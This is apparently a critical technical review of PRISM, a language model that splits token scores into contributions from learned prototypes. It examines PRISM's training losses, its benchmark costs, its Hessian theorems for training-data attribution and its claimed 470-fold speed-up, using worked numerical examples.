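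Ley and Adebayo (2025) announced the design in *PRISM*, a post for the company Guide Labs, and Ley and colleagues gave a full account in July 2026. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a larger model that links outputs to human-readable concepts. The idea behind PRISM comes from image classification, where prototype networks explain a label by showing a similar learned example. Earlier text generators also used prototypes, including the model in *Learning Sparse Prototypes for Text Generation* (2020), which picks an example sentence and edits it into a new one. Ley and colleagues claim theirs are the first prototype models to predict text one token at a time at the scale of large language models.

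### From a hidden state to a sum of prototypes

PRISM keeps the transformer, which produces the final hidden state $z_t$ (a vector of $d$ numbers), and the output matrix $W$, which turns that state into token scores. It adds $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which are also vectors of $d$ numbers. At each position, PRISM takes the cosine between the hidden state and each prototype, replaces negative values with zero, and keeps only the $k$ largest:

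$$a_{t,i}=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{z_t^\top p_i}{\|z_t\|\,\|p_i\|}\Big)\ \text{ if } i \text{ is among the top } k,\qquad a_{t,i}=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

These activations serve as weights for rebuilding the hidden state from the prototypes. The part that the prototypes miss is the residual $r_t$:

$$\hat z_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}\,p_i,\qquad r_t=z_t-\hat z_t.$$

Multiplying everything by $W$ splits the token scores in the same way:

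$$Wz_t=Wr_t+\sum_i a_{t,i}\,(Wp_i).$$

The vector $Wp_i$ contains a fixed score for every token in the vocabulary. Ley and colleagues call it the prototype's signature.

A direct copy of the image networks would learn a separate score for each pair of prototype and token. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that would take roughly 820 million extra parameters. PRISM uses the existing matrix $W$ for all prototypes, so it needs only 26 million at $d=1{,}600$. In Ley and Adebayo's small experiments, the direct version also took up to three times as long to reach the same accuracy.

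For example, a hidden state of (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6 with the prototypes (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−5, 0). With $k=2$, PRISM keeps the first two prototypes and rebuilds the hidden state exactly. With $k=1$, it keeps only (0, 5), rebuilds (0, 4) and leaves a residual of (3, 0). If a token's row in $W$ is (1, 2), its score is 11 in both cases. The prototype (0, 5) contributes 8, and the other 3 comes from (5, 0) when $k=2$ and from the residual when $k=1$.

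Ley and Adebayo point out that the score doesn't change, because the residual always makes up the difference. Deleting the prototype layer from a trained PRISM model would therefore leave its predictions unchanged. Any set of vectors, even random ones, would also split the scores exactly, so an exact split is no evidence that the parts mean anything. Whether they do depends on how the prototypes and the transformer were trained.

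### Reading one prediction

Ley and colleagues illustrate the split with a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt says that when something breaks, "it can be fixed with a little", and the model gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and these four explain much of the choice:

| Prototype | Pattern | Tokens it favours |
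|---|---|---|
| P605 | Idioms | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Repair in a figurative sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

"Help" therefore gets most of its score from P76 and P497, and "bit" gets most of its score from P605. The training texts near P884 mention care, love, effort and creativity, which fits its signature.

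Because the scores add up, the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their totals. As an invented example, suppose that P76 and P497 together add 3 to "help" and 1 to "bit", that P605 adds 1.5 to "bit" alone, and that everything else adds the same to both. "Help" then leads by 0.5, which makes it $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as "bit". Without P605, it would lead by 2 and be about 7.4 times as likely.

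A positive contribution doesn't by itself make a token more likely, since adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A prototype can also lower a token's score, because the entries in its signature can be negative even though its activation can't.

### Four losses, and the difference between a prototype and a dictionary entry

PRISM's training loss has four parts:

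$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{REC}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{REC}}+\lambda_{R_1}\mathcal L_{R_1}+\lambda_{R_2}\mathcal L_{R_2}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{REC}}$ is the average squared length of the residual, so lowering it makes the prototypes account for more of each hidden state. The prototypes cancel out of the final scores, so unless the training code holds the residual fixed, the cross-entropy gives them no gradient and only the other three losses change them.

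The first two losses alone would produce an ordinary sparse dictionary, a set of vectors that can approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. These vectors need not resemble the hidden state of any real token. Suppose that all hidden states are either (3, 4) or (4, 3). The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) can rebuild both exactly, with zero reconstruction loss, but the cosine between either vector and its nearest hidden state is only 0.8. A search for training text that matches (5, 0) would therefore find only partial matches.

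The two clustering losses correct this. For a batch of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathcal L_{R_1}=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i},\qquad \mathcal L_{R_2}=-\frac1N\sum_t\max_i a_{t,i}.$$

The first loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest token in the batch. In the example, it would turn (5, 0) towards (4, 3) and (0, 5) towards (3, 4), until both cosines reached 1. Used alone, it could let all the prototypes gather around a few common patterns and leave other tokens far from any of them. The second loss pulls each token towards its nearest prototype, but without the first, some prototypes could remain far from every token.

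The transformer trains at the same time as the prototypes, so hidden states and prototypes move towards each other. As a result, the model learns to produce more clustered hidden states than it otherwise would.

In the 2025 version, the clustering losses used the cosine similarity with every prototype. The 2026 version instead uses the activations, which are zero outside the top $k$, so neither clustering loss has any effect on a prototype that no token in the batch activates.

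### What clustering changes on TinyStories

Ley and colleagues tested these choices on TinyStories with a 124-million-parameter transformer. Their main measure, prototype coverage, is each prototype's highest activation over a long stream of validation text, averaged over all prototypes. They also rank the correct next token within each active prototype's signature and weight these ranks by the prototypes' contributions. A low rank means that the active prototypes specifically favour the correct token.

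Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models have 1,024 prototypes, with 16 active per token, and use standard clustering. The last column shows how much removing the residual increases cross-entropy.

| Setting | Cross-entropy | Coverage | Rank of correct token | Rise without residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 | 0.610 |
| Mild clustering | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 | 0.610 |
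| Standard clustering | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 | 0.636 |
| Strong clustering | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 | 0.726 |
| 8 active prototypes | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 5.3 | 0.951 |
| 64 active prototypes | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 43.1 | 0.196 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 8.1 | 0.569 |

Standard clustering raises coverage from 0.179 to 0.987, while cross-entropy rises only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. Coverage was bound to improve, since the first clustering loss optimises almost the same quantity. The rank is a more independent check, and it falls from 61.6 to 15.4. Mild clustering gets a slightly better rank for a sixth of the rise in cross-entropy, so most of the benefit comes very cheaply. (Each setting has a single value with no error estimate, and differences of a few thousandths in cross-entropy may be noise.)

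For the word "cake" in a story about a birthday, the top prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Ley and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, and its improvement was much larger than average.

Activating fewer prototypes makes each one more specific but makes predictions depend more on the residual. Even in the standard setting, removing the residual nearly doubles perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Removing the prototypes is far more damaging, raising cross-entropy by 8.1 to about 9.3, not far from the 10.8 of random guessing. This comparison somewhat overstates the prototypes' importance, because the reconstruction loss makes the residual a short vector, and a short vector gives similar scores to all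 tokens. Clustering explains little of the increase, since removing the dictionary vectors from the unclustered model raises cross-entropy by almost as much.

### The price at 1.6 billion parameters

In the largest model, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, 16,384 prototypes add 1.7% to the parameter count. On one H200 GPU, training ran at 40,400 tokens per second, or 97.3% of the speed of the same transformer without prototypes. Peak memory use rose from 49.1 to 50.9 GB. The relative overhead shrinks with scale, since the same number of prototypes would add 10% to the smallest model's parameter count.

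The more important drawback is lower accuracy. Ley and colleagues trained dense and PRISM models on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and on a Nemotron corpus that mixes web text with code and scientific data. They averaged accuracy over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Corpus and model size | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, PRISM |
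|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron, 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

As claimed, PRISM's average accuracy stays within 2.5 percentage points of the matched dense model's in all five pairs. But the benchmarks leave little room for a larger gap. Random guessing would score about 36% on average, so the dense Nemotron model is only 14 points above chance, and PRISM loses about a sixth of that. The drop is larger than average on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, from 45.2% to 40.3%.

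The gap is clearer in perplexity, which is 5% higher for PRISM than for the dense model at the largest FineWeb-Edu size and 10% to 15% higher in the other four comparisons. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, comes from a later run that used twice as many prototypes as the smaller models, activated 32 of them instead of 256, and halved the weight of the clustering losses. Because these settings changed too, its better result isn't evidence that the gap closes with scale.

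An earlier 1.6-billion-parameter run suggests how much the settings matter. In 2025, Ley and Adebayo reported a validation loss of 2.8368 for PRISM and 2.7242 for the dense model, and described PRISM as within 5% of the dense model. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 17.06 and 15.24, so PRISM's was 12% higher. The later run, with new settings and the same amount of data, reduced PRISM's perplexity to 15.96. The smaller models might also improve with the new settings, but their perplexities match the 2025 results, so nobody seems to have rerun them.

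On Nemotron, PRISM needed far more data to match the dense model, which had a perplexity of 15.50 after 10 billion tokens. PRISM's perplexity was 15.59 after 40 billion tokens and 15.26 after 50 billion, so it needed four to five times as many tokens. Because the two models have nearly the same speed per token, it also needed four to five times as much computation. If the results at 10 to 40 billion tokens are checkpoints from one long run, the comparison is slightly unfair to PRISM, because a model usually improves as the learning rate falls near the end of training.

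On FineWeb-Edu, PRISM reached a perplexity of 14.78 by the end of a second pass over the data, overtaking the dense model trained on 10 billion tokens. Ley and colleagues report no dense model trained on more than 10 billion tokens of either corpus. The longer PRISM runs therefore show that more training can close the gap with that dense model, but not how far ahead a dense model with the same amount of training would be.

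### Adding prototypes to a trained model

If prototypes could be added to a finished model, pretraining could avoid this penalty. Ley and colleagues tried this with a dense TinyStories model by freezing the transformer and training 1,024 prototypes and a new output matrix. In some runs, they also trained a small adapter that could adjust the final hidden state.

Prediction barely worsened, with a cross-entropy between 1.227 and 1.249, compared with 1.251 for PRISM trained from scratch. The prototypes provided 60% to 72% of the positive contributions to the correct token's score, compared with 94% in PRISM. But their coverage was at most 0.473 with only the first clustering loss and 0.359 with both. The average activation of a token's nearest prototype was at most 0.317, compared with 0.869 in PRISM.

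Ley and colleagues conclude that the transformer and the prototypes need to train together. The low similarity between tokens and their nearest prototypes supports this, since a frozen transformer can't gather its hidden states into clusters.

The low coverage is weaker evidence. Coverage only requires each prototype to lie near some token, and using 1,024 hidden states from real text as prototypes would achieve that in a frozen model. The experiment started from random vectors instead, and the clustering losses don't move prototypes that no token activates. Starting from clusters of real hidden states might therefore work much better. Ley and colleagues also didn't try fine-tuning the whole transformer, which would take less computation than pretraining a new one.

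### Looking up the texts near a prototype

Ley and Adebayo proposed a very simple form of attribution. One pass over the training data collects, for each prototype $i$, a set $S_i$ of the token positions that activate it most. To attribute a generated token, PRISM combines the lists of its active prototypes:

$$\mathcal A_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}\,\mu_{S_i}.$$

Here $\mu_{S_i}$ distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions in $S_i$, usually evenly. With even weights, if a prototype has an activation of 0.4 and a list of ten positions, each position gets a score of 0.04. A query needs no gradient, no Hessian and no search of the corpus, because the forward pass that generates the token already computes the activations.

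A lookup can show which recurring pattern the model matched to the text so far, with real examples of it. Often that pattern is linguistic rather than a topic or a fact. An automatic labelling of the 16,384 prototypes in the 1.6-billion-parameter model classed about 35% as word forms and about 20% as grammatical scaffolding.

However, the score doesn't depend on the token the model generated. After "fixed with a little", the lookup returns the same texts with the same scores whether the next word is "love" or "bit". Weighting each list by its prototype's contribution to the chosen token would fix this, and the signatures already provide the necessary numbers.

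The lookup also ignores which word came next in the training text, which is a harder problem. The model computes a hidden state before it sees the next token, so passages that differ only in that token activate the same prototypes. Yet training on "fixed with a little glue" makes "love" less likely after "fixed with a little". One prototype in the FineWeb-Edu model completes place names, and its strongest tokens are "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order. One of the training contexts near it is "The Riverwalk in San", which presumably continues with "Antonio". A lookup could therefore present this text as a source for "San Francisco", although training on it would have favoured "Antonio".

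A text can also lie close to a prototype without having helped form it. Ley and colleagues measured coverage on validation text, which the model hadn't trained on, and still found values near 1. A lookup in texts the model had never seen would thus return equally close matches. Ley and Adebayo also found that the similarity of the nearest texts levels off after scanning about 1% of the training data. Many texts must then be about equally close, and the list of nearest texts depends partly on which ones the scan reached. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably change very little.

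Sharing a prototype isn't a very specific connection either. In the TinyStories model, 73% of random pairs of tokens shared at least one active prototype. If every token activated 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random, only about 22% of pairs would. Some prototypes must therefore be active on a large share of tokens, and a developer can learn little about any particular output from their lists.

Ley and colleagues have better evidence for the link between prototypes and outputs, because they can change a prototype's contribution and see how the output changes. They used keywords to flag 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, then subtracted five times their contribution during generation. Across 50,000 pairs of outputs, a judging model's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of writing quality. This shows only that the prototypes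 affect the output, although Ley and colleagues describe it as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data. A model trained without the texts near those prototypes might have learned the same behaviour from other texts.

Unlike an influence function, the lookup does not estimate how a training text changes the model's parameters. It also leaves out the residual and the transformer, even though the transformer determines which prototypes become active. In the 2026 paper, Ley and colleagues therefore add a score based on gradients with respect to the prototypes. This score takes the next token in the training text into account, and their claims about a better-behaved Hessian and faster attribution are based on it.

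## What PRISM changes about the Hessian and the cost of attribution

In 2026, Ley and colleagues added a score that, unlike the prototype lookup, uses gradients and a Hessian, but only with respect to the prototypes. It estimates how a training token would move the prototype vectors and how that movement would change the query, holding the transformer and the output matrix fixed.

This makes the problem much smaller, since the largest model's prototypes have only about 26 million parameters. Their Hessian would still have about 690 trillion entries, far too many to invert directly. Ley and colleagues avoid this by proving that the Hessian has a simple structure and showing that a short record can replace each training token's gradient.

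### The Hessian with the active prototypes held fixed

Their first result, Theorem 4.1, covers the reconstruction loss and the two clustering losses. Let $a_t$ be the list of all $K$ prototype activations on token $t$, most of which are zero. If the activations in the reconstruction stay fixed while the prototypes move slightly, the Hessian is

$$H=\eta\,G_A\otimes I_d+\mathrm{diag}(B_1,\dots,B_K),\qquad G_A=\sum_t a_ta_t^\top.$$

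The first term comes from the reconstruction loss. $G_A$ is the co-usage matrix, with one row and one column per prototype. Its entry for two prototypes is the product of their activations, summed over all training tokens, so it is large when both are often strongly active on the same token. The constant $\eta$ comes from averaging the loss, and $\otimes I_d$ means that the same coupling applies to each of the $d$ coordinates separately. Prototypes are coupled because PRISM rebuilds a hidden state by adding up its active prototypes, so moving one changes the best position for the others.

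The second term comes from the clustering losses. Each part of these losses involves one token and one prototype, so it adds curvature to that prototype's block, $B_k$, and never links two prototypes.

With 16,384 prototypes, this structure lets the Hessian be stored as about 320 million numbers, roughly two million times fewer than the full matrix. $G_A$ accounts for 268 million of these, and the rest are two vectors and a few constants for each block.

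For example, suppose a model has three prototypes, for repairs, kindness and food, and only three training tokens. Their activations are (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which gives

$$G_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.96&0\\0.96&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The repair and kindness prototypes are strongly coupled, and the food prototype is coupled to neither. Suppose a query's gradient is 1 on the repair prototype and 0 on the other two, $\eta=1$, and clustering adds the same curvature $D$ to every prototype. If $D=0.1$, multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian gives 3.8 for repair, −3.3 for kindness and 0 for food. A training token that activates only the kindness prototype can therefore affect the query almost as much as one that activates the repair prototype.

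If $D=10$, the results are 0.092, −0.008 and 0, so nearly all of the effect now stays with the repair prototype. Ley and colleagues call this localised curvature. It suggests that if the coupling is weak enough, attribution can take the shortcut of ignoring it and dividing each prototype's gradient by a single number.

### What the condition-number theorem bounds

Theorem 4.2 describes how far that shortcut can go wrong. It replaces each clustering block with a single number,

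$$D_k=\frac{A_k}{\|p_k\|^2}.$$

$A_k$ combines the prototype's activation on its nearest token with its activations on all the tokens that have it as their nearest prototype, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding clustering loss. $D_k$ is therefore high for a prototype at the centre of many tokens. Dividing the co-usage matrix by these local curvatures gives the normalised coupling matrix,

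$$M=\eta\,D^{-1/2}G_AD^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of all the $D_k$. After the same rescaling, the simplified Hessian $D+\eta G_A$ becomes $I+M$. $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, so those of $I+M$ lie between 1 and $1+\lambda_{\max}(M)$, and the condition number obeys

$$\kappa(I+M)\le 1+\lambda_{\max}(M).$$

The proof holds for any positive $D$ and any co-usage matrix, so it doesn't show that clustering weakens the coupling in practice. To test this, Ley and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with 4,096 prototypes on TinyStories at several clustering strengths. Without clustering, the most connected 5% of prototypes accounted for 94.6% of all co-usage. With strong clustering, their share fell to 65.1%. The largest eigenvalues of $M$, which matter for the theorem, also fell.

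The most striking figure Ley and colleagues report is the drop in the condition number of $M$ itself, from $6.18\times10^7$ to $4.56\times10^2$. But the theorem bounds the condition number of $I+M$, which can behave quite differently, as the three-prototype example shows.

| Curvature from clustering, $D$ | Condition number of $M$ | Condition number of $I+M$ | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
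| 0.1 | 49 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 49 | 2.85 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 49 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

Raising $D$ makes the rescaled Hessian much easier to invert, but the condition number of $M$ stays at 49. Conversely, if the eigenvalues of $M$ range from 0.0000001 to 10, its condition number is 100 million, while that of $I+M$ is 11. A rarely active prototype can produce such a small eigenvalue.

The condition number of $I+M$ cannot exceed that of $M$, so 456 is an upper limit for the strongly clustered model. The figure of 62 million for the unclustered model is also only an upper limit, and the true value could be far lower. It is unclear what that figure measures, because with both clustering weights at zero, every $D_k$ is zero and $M$ doesn't exist. Ley and colleagues must have used some other scaling for that model.

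The fall in the largest eigenvalues is also partly mechanical. The clustering weights are factors in $D_k$, so doubling both would halve $M$ even if the trained model didn't change. The shift in co-usage away from the most connected prototypes is better evidence because $G_A$ doesn't contain the weights.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the condition numbers of at least 68 million that follow from Klochkov and Liu's estimates for dense models, because those describe whole networks without damping or rescaling. Rescaling can help dense models too, and ASTRA does something similar with EK-FAC. With a damping of 5, the limits for the same dense models were between 157 and 1,121, a range that includes 456.

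Ley and colleagues compare clustering to damping, but point out that clustering adds a different amount of curvature for each prototype. Damping also distorts the answer by adding curvature that the training loss didn't have, whereas the curvature from clustering is part of the loss that trained the prototypes.

### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 4.1, which Ley and colleagues call exact, is exact only for a simplified problem in which activations are fixed. In the real model, a prototype's activation is its cosine with the hidden state, so it changes when the prototype turns. For example, a hidden state of (2, 0) and a prototype of (1, 0) have an activation of 1 and leave a residual of (1, 0). If the prototype turns because its second coordinate changes slightly, half the squared residual has a curvature of 1 with the activation fixed and 2 with the activation recalculated. The theorem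 also assumes that the same prototypes stay active and that each token keeps the same nearest prototype.

The clustering losses depend only on a prototype's direction, not its length, so their curvature along that direction is zero. Theorem 4.2 simplifies further by using $D_k$ for the whole block, which assumes the same positive curvature in every direction, including that one.

The actual block can have a negative eigenvalue if the tokens around a prototype aren't centred on it. For a prototype at (2, 0) whose only token points along (0.8, 0.6), with a clustering weight of 1, the eigenvalues are 0.28 and −0.08. Ley and colleagues prove that the negative eigenvalues are small when the tokens are well centred, and their TinyStories measurements suggest that the tokens usually are. The reconstruction term also adds curvature along the prototype's length, but the bound doesn't quantify it.

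Omitting cross-entropy matters more. The omission is partly justified, because cross-entropy gives the prototypes no gradient unless the residual stays fixed. However, the attribution score does hold the residual fixed, and it uses each training token's cross-entropy gradient.

The training gradients therefore come from cross-entropy and clustering, while the curvature in the theorem comes from reconstruction and clustering. In Koh and Liang's derivation, both come from the same loss, because the formula describes how the minimum of that loss moves. With this curvature, PRISM's score resembles an influence function but isn't the influence function of any single training objective.

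Including cross-entropy would also complicate the structure. With the residual fixed, its Gauss-Newton Hessian is

$$\sum_t a_ta_t^\top\otimes W^\top S_tW,$$

up to a constant, where $W$ is the output matrix and $S_t=\mathrm{diag}(p_t)-p_tp_t^\top$, with $p_t$ the predicted probabilities. This links the same pairs of prototypes as before, but the identity matrix has given way to a matrix that differs from token to token and may have very uneven eigenvalues. Neither theorem limits the condition number in that case.

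The co-usage term also appears outside PRISM, whenever a fixed set of sparse activations reconstructs a vector under a squared-error loss. A sparse dictionary fitted to an ordinary, already trained model therefore has the same term. Only the clustering blocks depend on PRISM's extra losses. Ley and colleagues tested attribution only on a PRISM model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires training the transformer and the prototypes together.

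### Turning a gradient into a short record

The second part of the method is easier to justify. Suppose that a training token $s$ activates prototype $i$ with strength $a_{s,i}$, and that the token that comes next is $y$. The cross-entropy gradient for that prototype is

$$\nabla_{p_i}L_s=a_{s,i}\,e_s,\qquad e_s=W^\top\pi_s-W_y.$$

$\pi_s$ is the distribution over next tokens that the prototypes would give without the residual. $W^\top\pi_s$ is the average output vector under that distribution, and $W_y$ is the output vector of the actual next token. A training step would therefore move each active prototype towards $W_y$ and away from the average. An inactive prototype has an activation of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

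With 16,384 prototypes and 32 active, the gradient is zero for all but 0.2% of the prototypes. The nonzero parts are all multiples of the same vector $e_s$. Ley and colleagues therefore store the identifiers and activations of the active prototypes, the next token and a compact summary of $\pi_s$ instead of the gradient, and compute the score from these when a query arrives. The clustering losses add terms that need only a few more statistics.

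If attribution ignores the coupling between prototypes and divides by $D_i$, the cross-entropy part of the score for training token $s$ and query $q$ reduces to

$$S(s\to q)=(e_q\cdot e_s)\sum_i\frac{a_{q,i}\,a_{s,i}}{D_i}.$$

The sum measures how far the two tokens activate the same prototypes. Dividing by $D_i$ gives less weight to prototypes at the centre of many tokens, much as TF-IDF gives less weight to common words. The factor in front compares the errors of the two predictions. (For the query, $e_q$ uses the model's full predicted distribution.)

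This corrects a flaw in the earlier lookup, which ignored the next token. Suppose only "Francisco" and "Antonio" can follow "San", with equal probabilities and output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the query "San Francisco", the error vector is (−0.5, 0.5). A training text that continues with "Francisco" has the same error vector, so the product is 0.5 and the new score counts the text in favor of the output. A text that continues with "Antonio" has the error vector (0.5, −0.5), so the product is −0.5 and the text counts against the output.

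Much of this shortcut does not require prototypes. RISE compares the same kind of error vector in ordinary models and also avoids a backward pass. PRISM's contribution is to replace the dense hidden state with a short list of prototypes.

### Storage and the remaining sweep

Two bytes are enough to identify one of 16,384 prototypes, and two more can hold its activation, so a token with 32 active prototypes takes 128 bytes. For 10 billion training tokens, that comes to about 1.3 terabytes, which is 64 times the size of the text if each token is stored in two bytes. The smaller PRISM models activate 256 prototypes per token, so their records would take about 10 terabytes.

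Of the other fields, the next token adds only 20 GB, but the summary of the predicted distribution could be large, and Ley and colleagues don't specify its size. Keeping the 16 most likely tokens and their probabilities would add 0.64 TB. Storing the vector $W^\top\pi_s$ in full would add 32 TB, which is why they need a summary.

PRISM's prototype identifiers and activations alone would take about 20 terabytes for the 160 billion tokens that TrackStar searched. TrackStar's database takes 87 terabytes, and scaling up the small LoRIF setting gives about 6 terabytes. The three methods use different models, so the comparison is rough, but PRISM's sparsity doesn't make its total storage unusually small. One reason is that PRISM keeps a record for every token, whereas TrackStar and LoRIF keep one for each passage.

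Building the records still takes a sweep over the corpus with the finished model. Because the formula gives the gradient directly, the sweep needs no backward pass and takes about a third of the computation of an ordinary gradient sweep, whatever the size of the corpus.

Computation at query time grows with the number of training tokens times the number of active prototypes. Ley and colleagues emphasise that this is linear in the size of the dataset, but so is any search that reads stored gradients one by one. Sparsity could in principle reduce the computation further, because with the simplified curvature, a training token that shares no prototype with the query scores zero on the cross-entropy part, and an index could skip it. However, most random token pairs in the standard TinyStories model share a prototype, which limits how many tokens an index could skip.

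### Where the 470-fold speed-up comes from

Ley and colleagues timed the method on a 124-million-parameter PRISM model trained on TinyStories. They used five query contexts with four to eight target tokens each, scored individual training tokens, and combined the scores to rank training sequences. Each method ran on the same GPU with 20 GB of memory.

Scoring with full prototype gradients was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, because every training sequence still had to go through the transformer. Scoring from the stored records was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC. Restricting the calculation to prototypes therefore accounts for a factor of about 2, and caching accounts for the remaining factor of about 235.

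Other methods also become hundreds of times faster once they can read from a cache. Li and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 small, which also has 124 million parameters.

| Method | Speed relative to EK-FAC | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full prototype gradients | 2 times | not measured |
| PRISM, stored records | 470 times | not measured |
| LoGra, 1/64 projection | 340 times | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, 1/16 projection, rank 1 | 2,800 times | 0.207 |
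| LoRIF, 1/256 projection, rank 1 | 25,000 times | 0.139 |

The two groups used different data, hardware and EK-FAC software, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. Even so, the table contains no evidence that PRISM's cache is faster than a cache of compressed gradients from an ordinary model. Ley and colleagues don't compare the two caches. They only cite LoRIF and don't mention LoGra, and their appendices contain proofs, training settings and steering examples but no further attribution tests.

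In the one comparison at equal storage, random projections of EK-FAC's gradients had lower recall than PRISM's records. That is encouraging, but a method designed to save storage, such as LoRIF, would probably have been a stronger baseline.

The 470-fold speed-up also covers only the time per query once the records exist, and excludes the sweep that creates them. If the comparison includes a whole gradient sweep for each EK-FAC query, processing several hundred queries together, as Grosse and colleagues did, would remove most of PRISM's advantage, except in a service that has to answer queries as they arrive.

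Ley and colleagues expect speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times, depending on the model and the hardware. The speed-up could well be greater for larger models, because the time to compute a gradient grows with the number of parameters, whereas the time to score a stored record depends mainly on how many prototypes are active.

### How much of the ranking survives

Ley and colleagues checked what the shortcuts lose by comparing the cached score with the score from full prototype gradients. The cached score, which uses $D$ instead of the whole prototype Hessian, preserved roughly 80% of the top 5% of training sequences, compared with 5% for a random selection. It also did better than a score that used full gradients but ignored curvature, so dividing by $D_i$ matters more than the numbers the cache leaves out.

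This is good evidence that the cached score approximates the slower prototype score, but weaker evidence that the two agree on the few texts a user would read. In a corpus of 156 million sequences, the top 5% contains 7.8 million, so two methods could share 80% of those and still have none of their top ten in common.

Ley and colleagues used EK-FAC as an outside reference. They found that its rankings overlapped substantially with PRISM's, and that PRISM's scores agreed with it better when the scores accounted for curvature. They describe EK-FAC as a strong reference rather than the ground truth, which matters because its own LDS on GPT-2 was only 0.394.

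Agreement with such a reference is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, if one method's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with EK-FAC's, and EK-FAC's had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effects of retraining, the first method's correlation with those effects could be anywhere between −0.50 and 0.97. Only a direct test can narrow that range, and Ley and colleagues didn't retrain any model without the texts that PRISM ranked highly.

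Scores for single tokens also have to be combined before they can be used to rank documents. Ley and colleagues leave open the question of whether token scores add up to a sensible score for a sequence. Standard phrases such as "For more information, please" appear in countless documents and could contribute to many rankings without identifying a particular source. The problem that Yu and colleagues found in gradient methods could also arise here, since the error vector $e_s$ shrinks too for tokens that the prototypes predict confidently.

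### Moving a prototype leaves the real output unchanged

The score measures how the query would change if training moved the prototypes. In the real model, moving the prototypes alone has no effect because the residual offsets the change.

In the earlier example with a hidden state of (3, 4) and the single active prototype (0, 5), a token whose row in $W$ is (1, 2) gets a score of 11. If training lengthens the prototype to (0, 6), its contribution grows from (0, 4) to (0, 4.8). The token's score would rise to 12.6 with the old residual of (3, 0), but PRISM recalculates the residual as (3, −0.8), so the score stays at 11.

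Ley and colleagues hold the residual fixed to isolate the prototypes' part of the prediction. The score therefore treats the transformer and the output matrix as constant, even though all the real effects of training on a text reach the output through them. In the largest model, those two components contain more than 98% of the parameters.

The score may still be a good indicator of those effects. Two tokens with similar hidden states and similar prediction errors have similar gradients in the output layer of any model, and PRISM's formula compares compressed versions of those states and errors. But the score would then be a fast measure of similarity that tends to correlate with influence, and experiments would be needed to determine how closely.

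As further evidence that the prototypes matter, Ley and colleagues trained small linear controllers that raise or lower the contributions of active prototypes while the 1.6-billion-parameter model stays frozen. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 2.72 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for controllers built on a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of features fitted to the same model after training. The average excludes benchmarks with only two answer options because neither method gave consistent gains on them. More than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, ARC-Easy, and the autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with 10 billion for the prototypes.

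They then traced some of the corrected answers to training texts. For a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the controller changed the answer from "white light" to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening others for electricity and heat. The texts near those prototypes explained that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. These texts support the new answer, but nobody has shown that the model learned the fact from them. The correction also depends on the benchmark's training questions, which were used to train the controller.

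### The authors' replies, and who made the claims

Ley and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They reply that PRISM is meant to explain one fixed model, by showing which prototypes a training text and an output share and what happens when someone changes those prototypes' contributions. Retraining tests something different, and they don't consider it the only valid standard for explaining a particular model. They also expect retraining to change the transformer's hidden states and therefore which prototypes become active, so they propose placing prototypes inside the transformer's layers too, so that attribution could follow those changes.

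The reply is partly reasonable, since same-seed retraining, average retraining and local sensitivity are different targets. But a score for local sensitivity should predict how the finished model's output responds to a small amount of extra training, and PRISM's score holds most of that response fixed. A tail-patch test could have checked this without retraining. An LDS test would also have been feasible for a model of this size, since Li and colleagues trained 500 GPT-2 models to evaluate LoRIF. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step.

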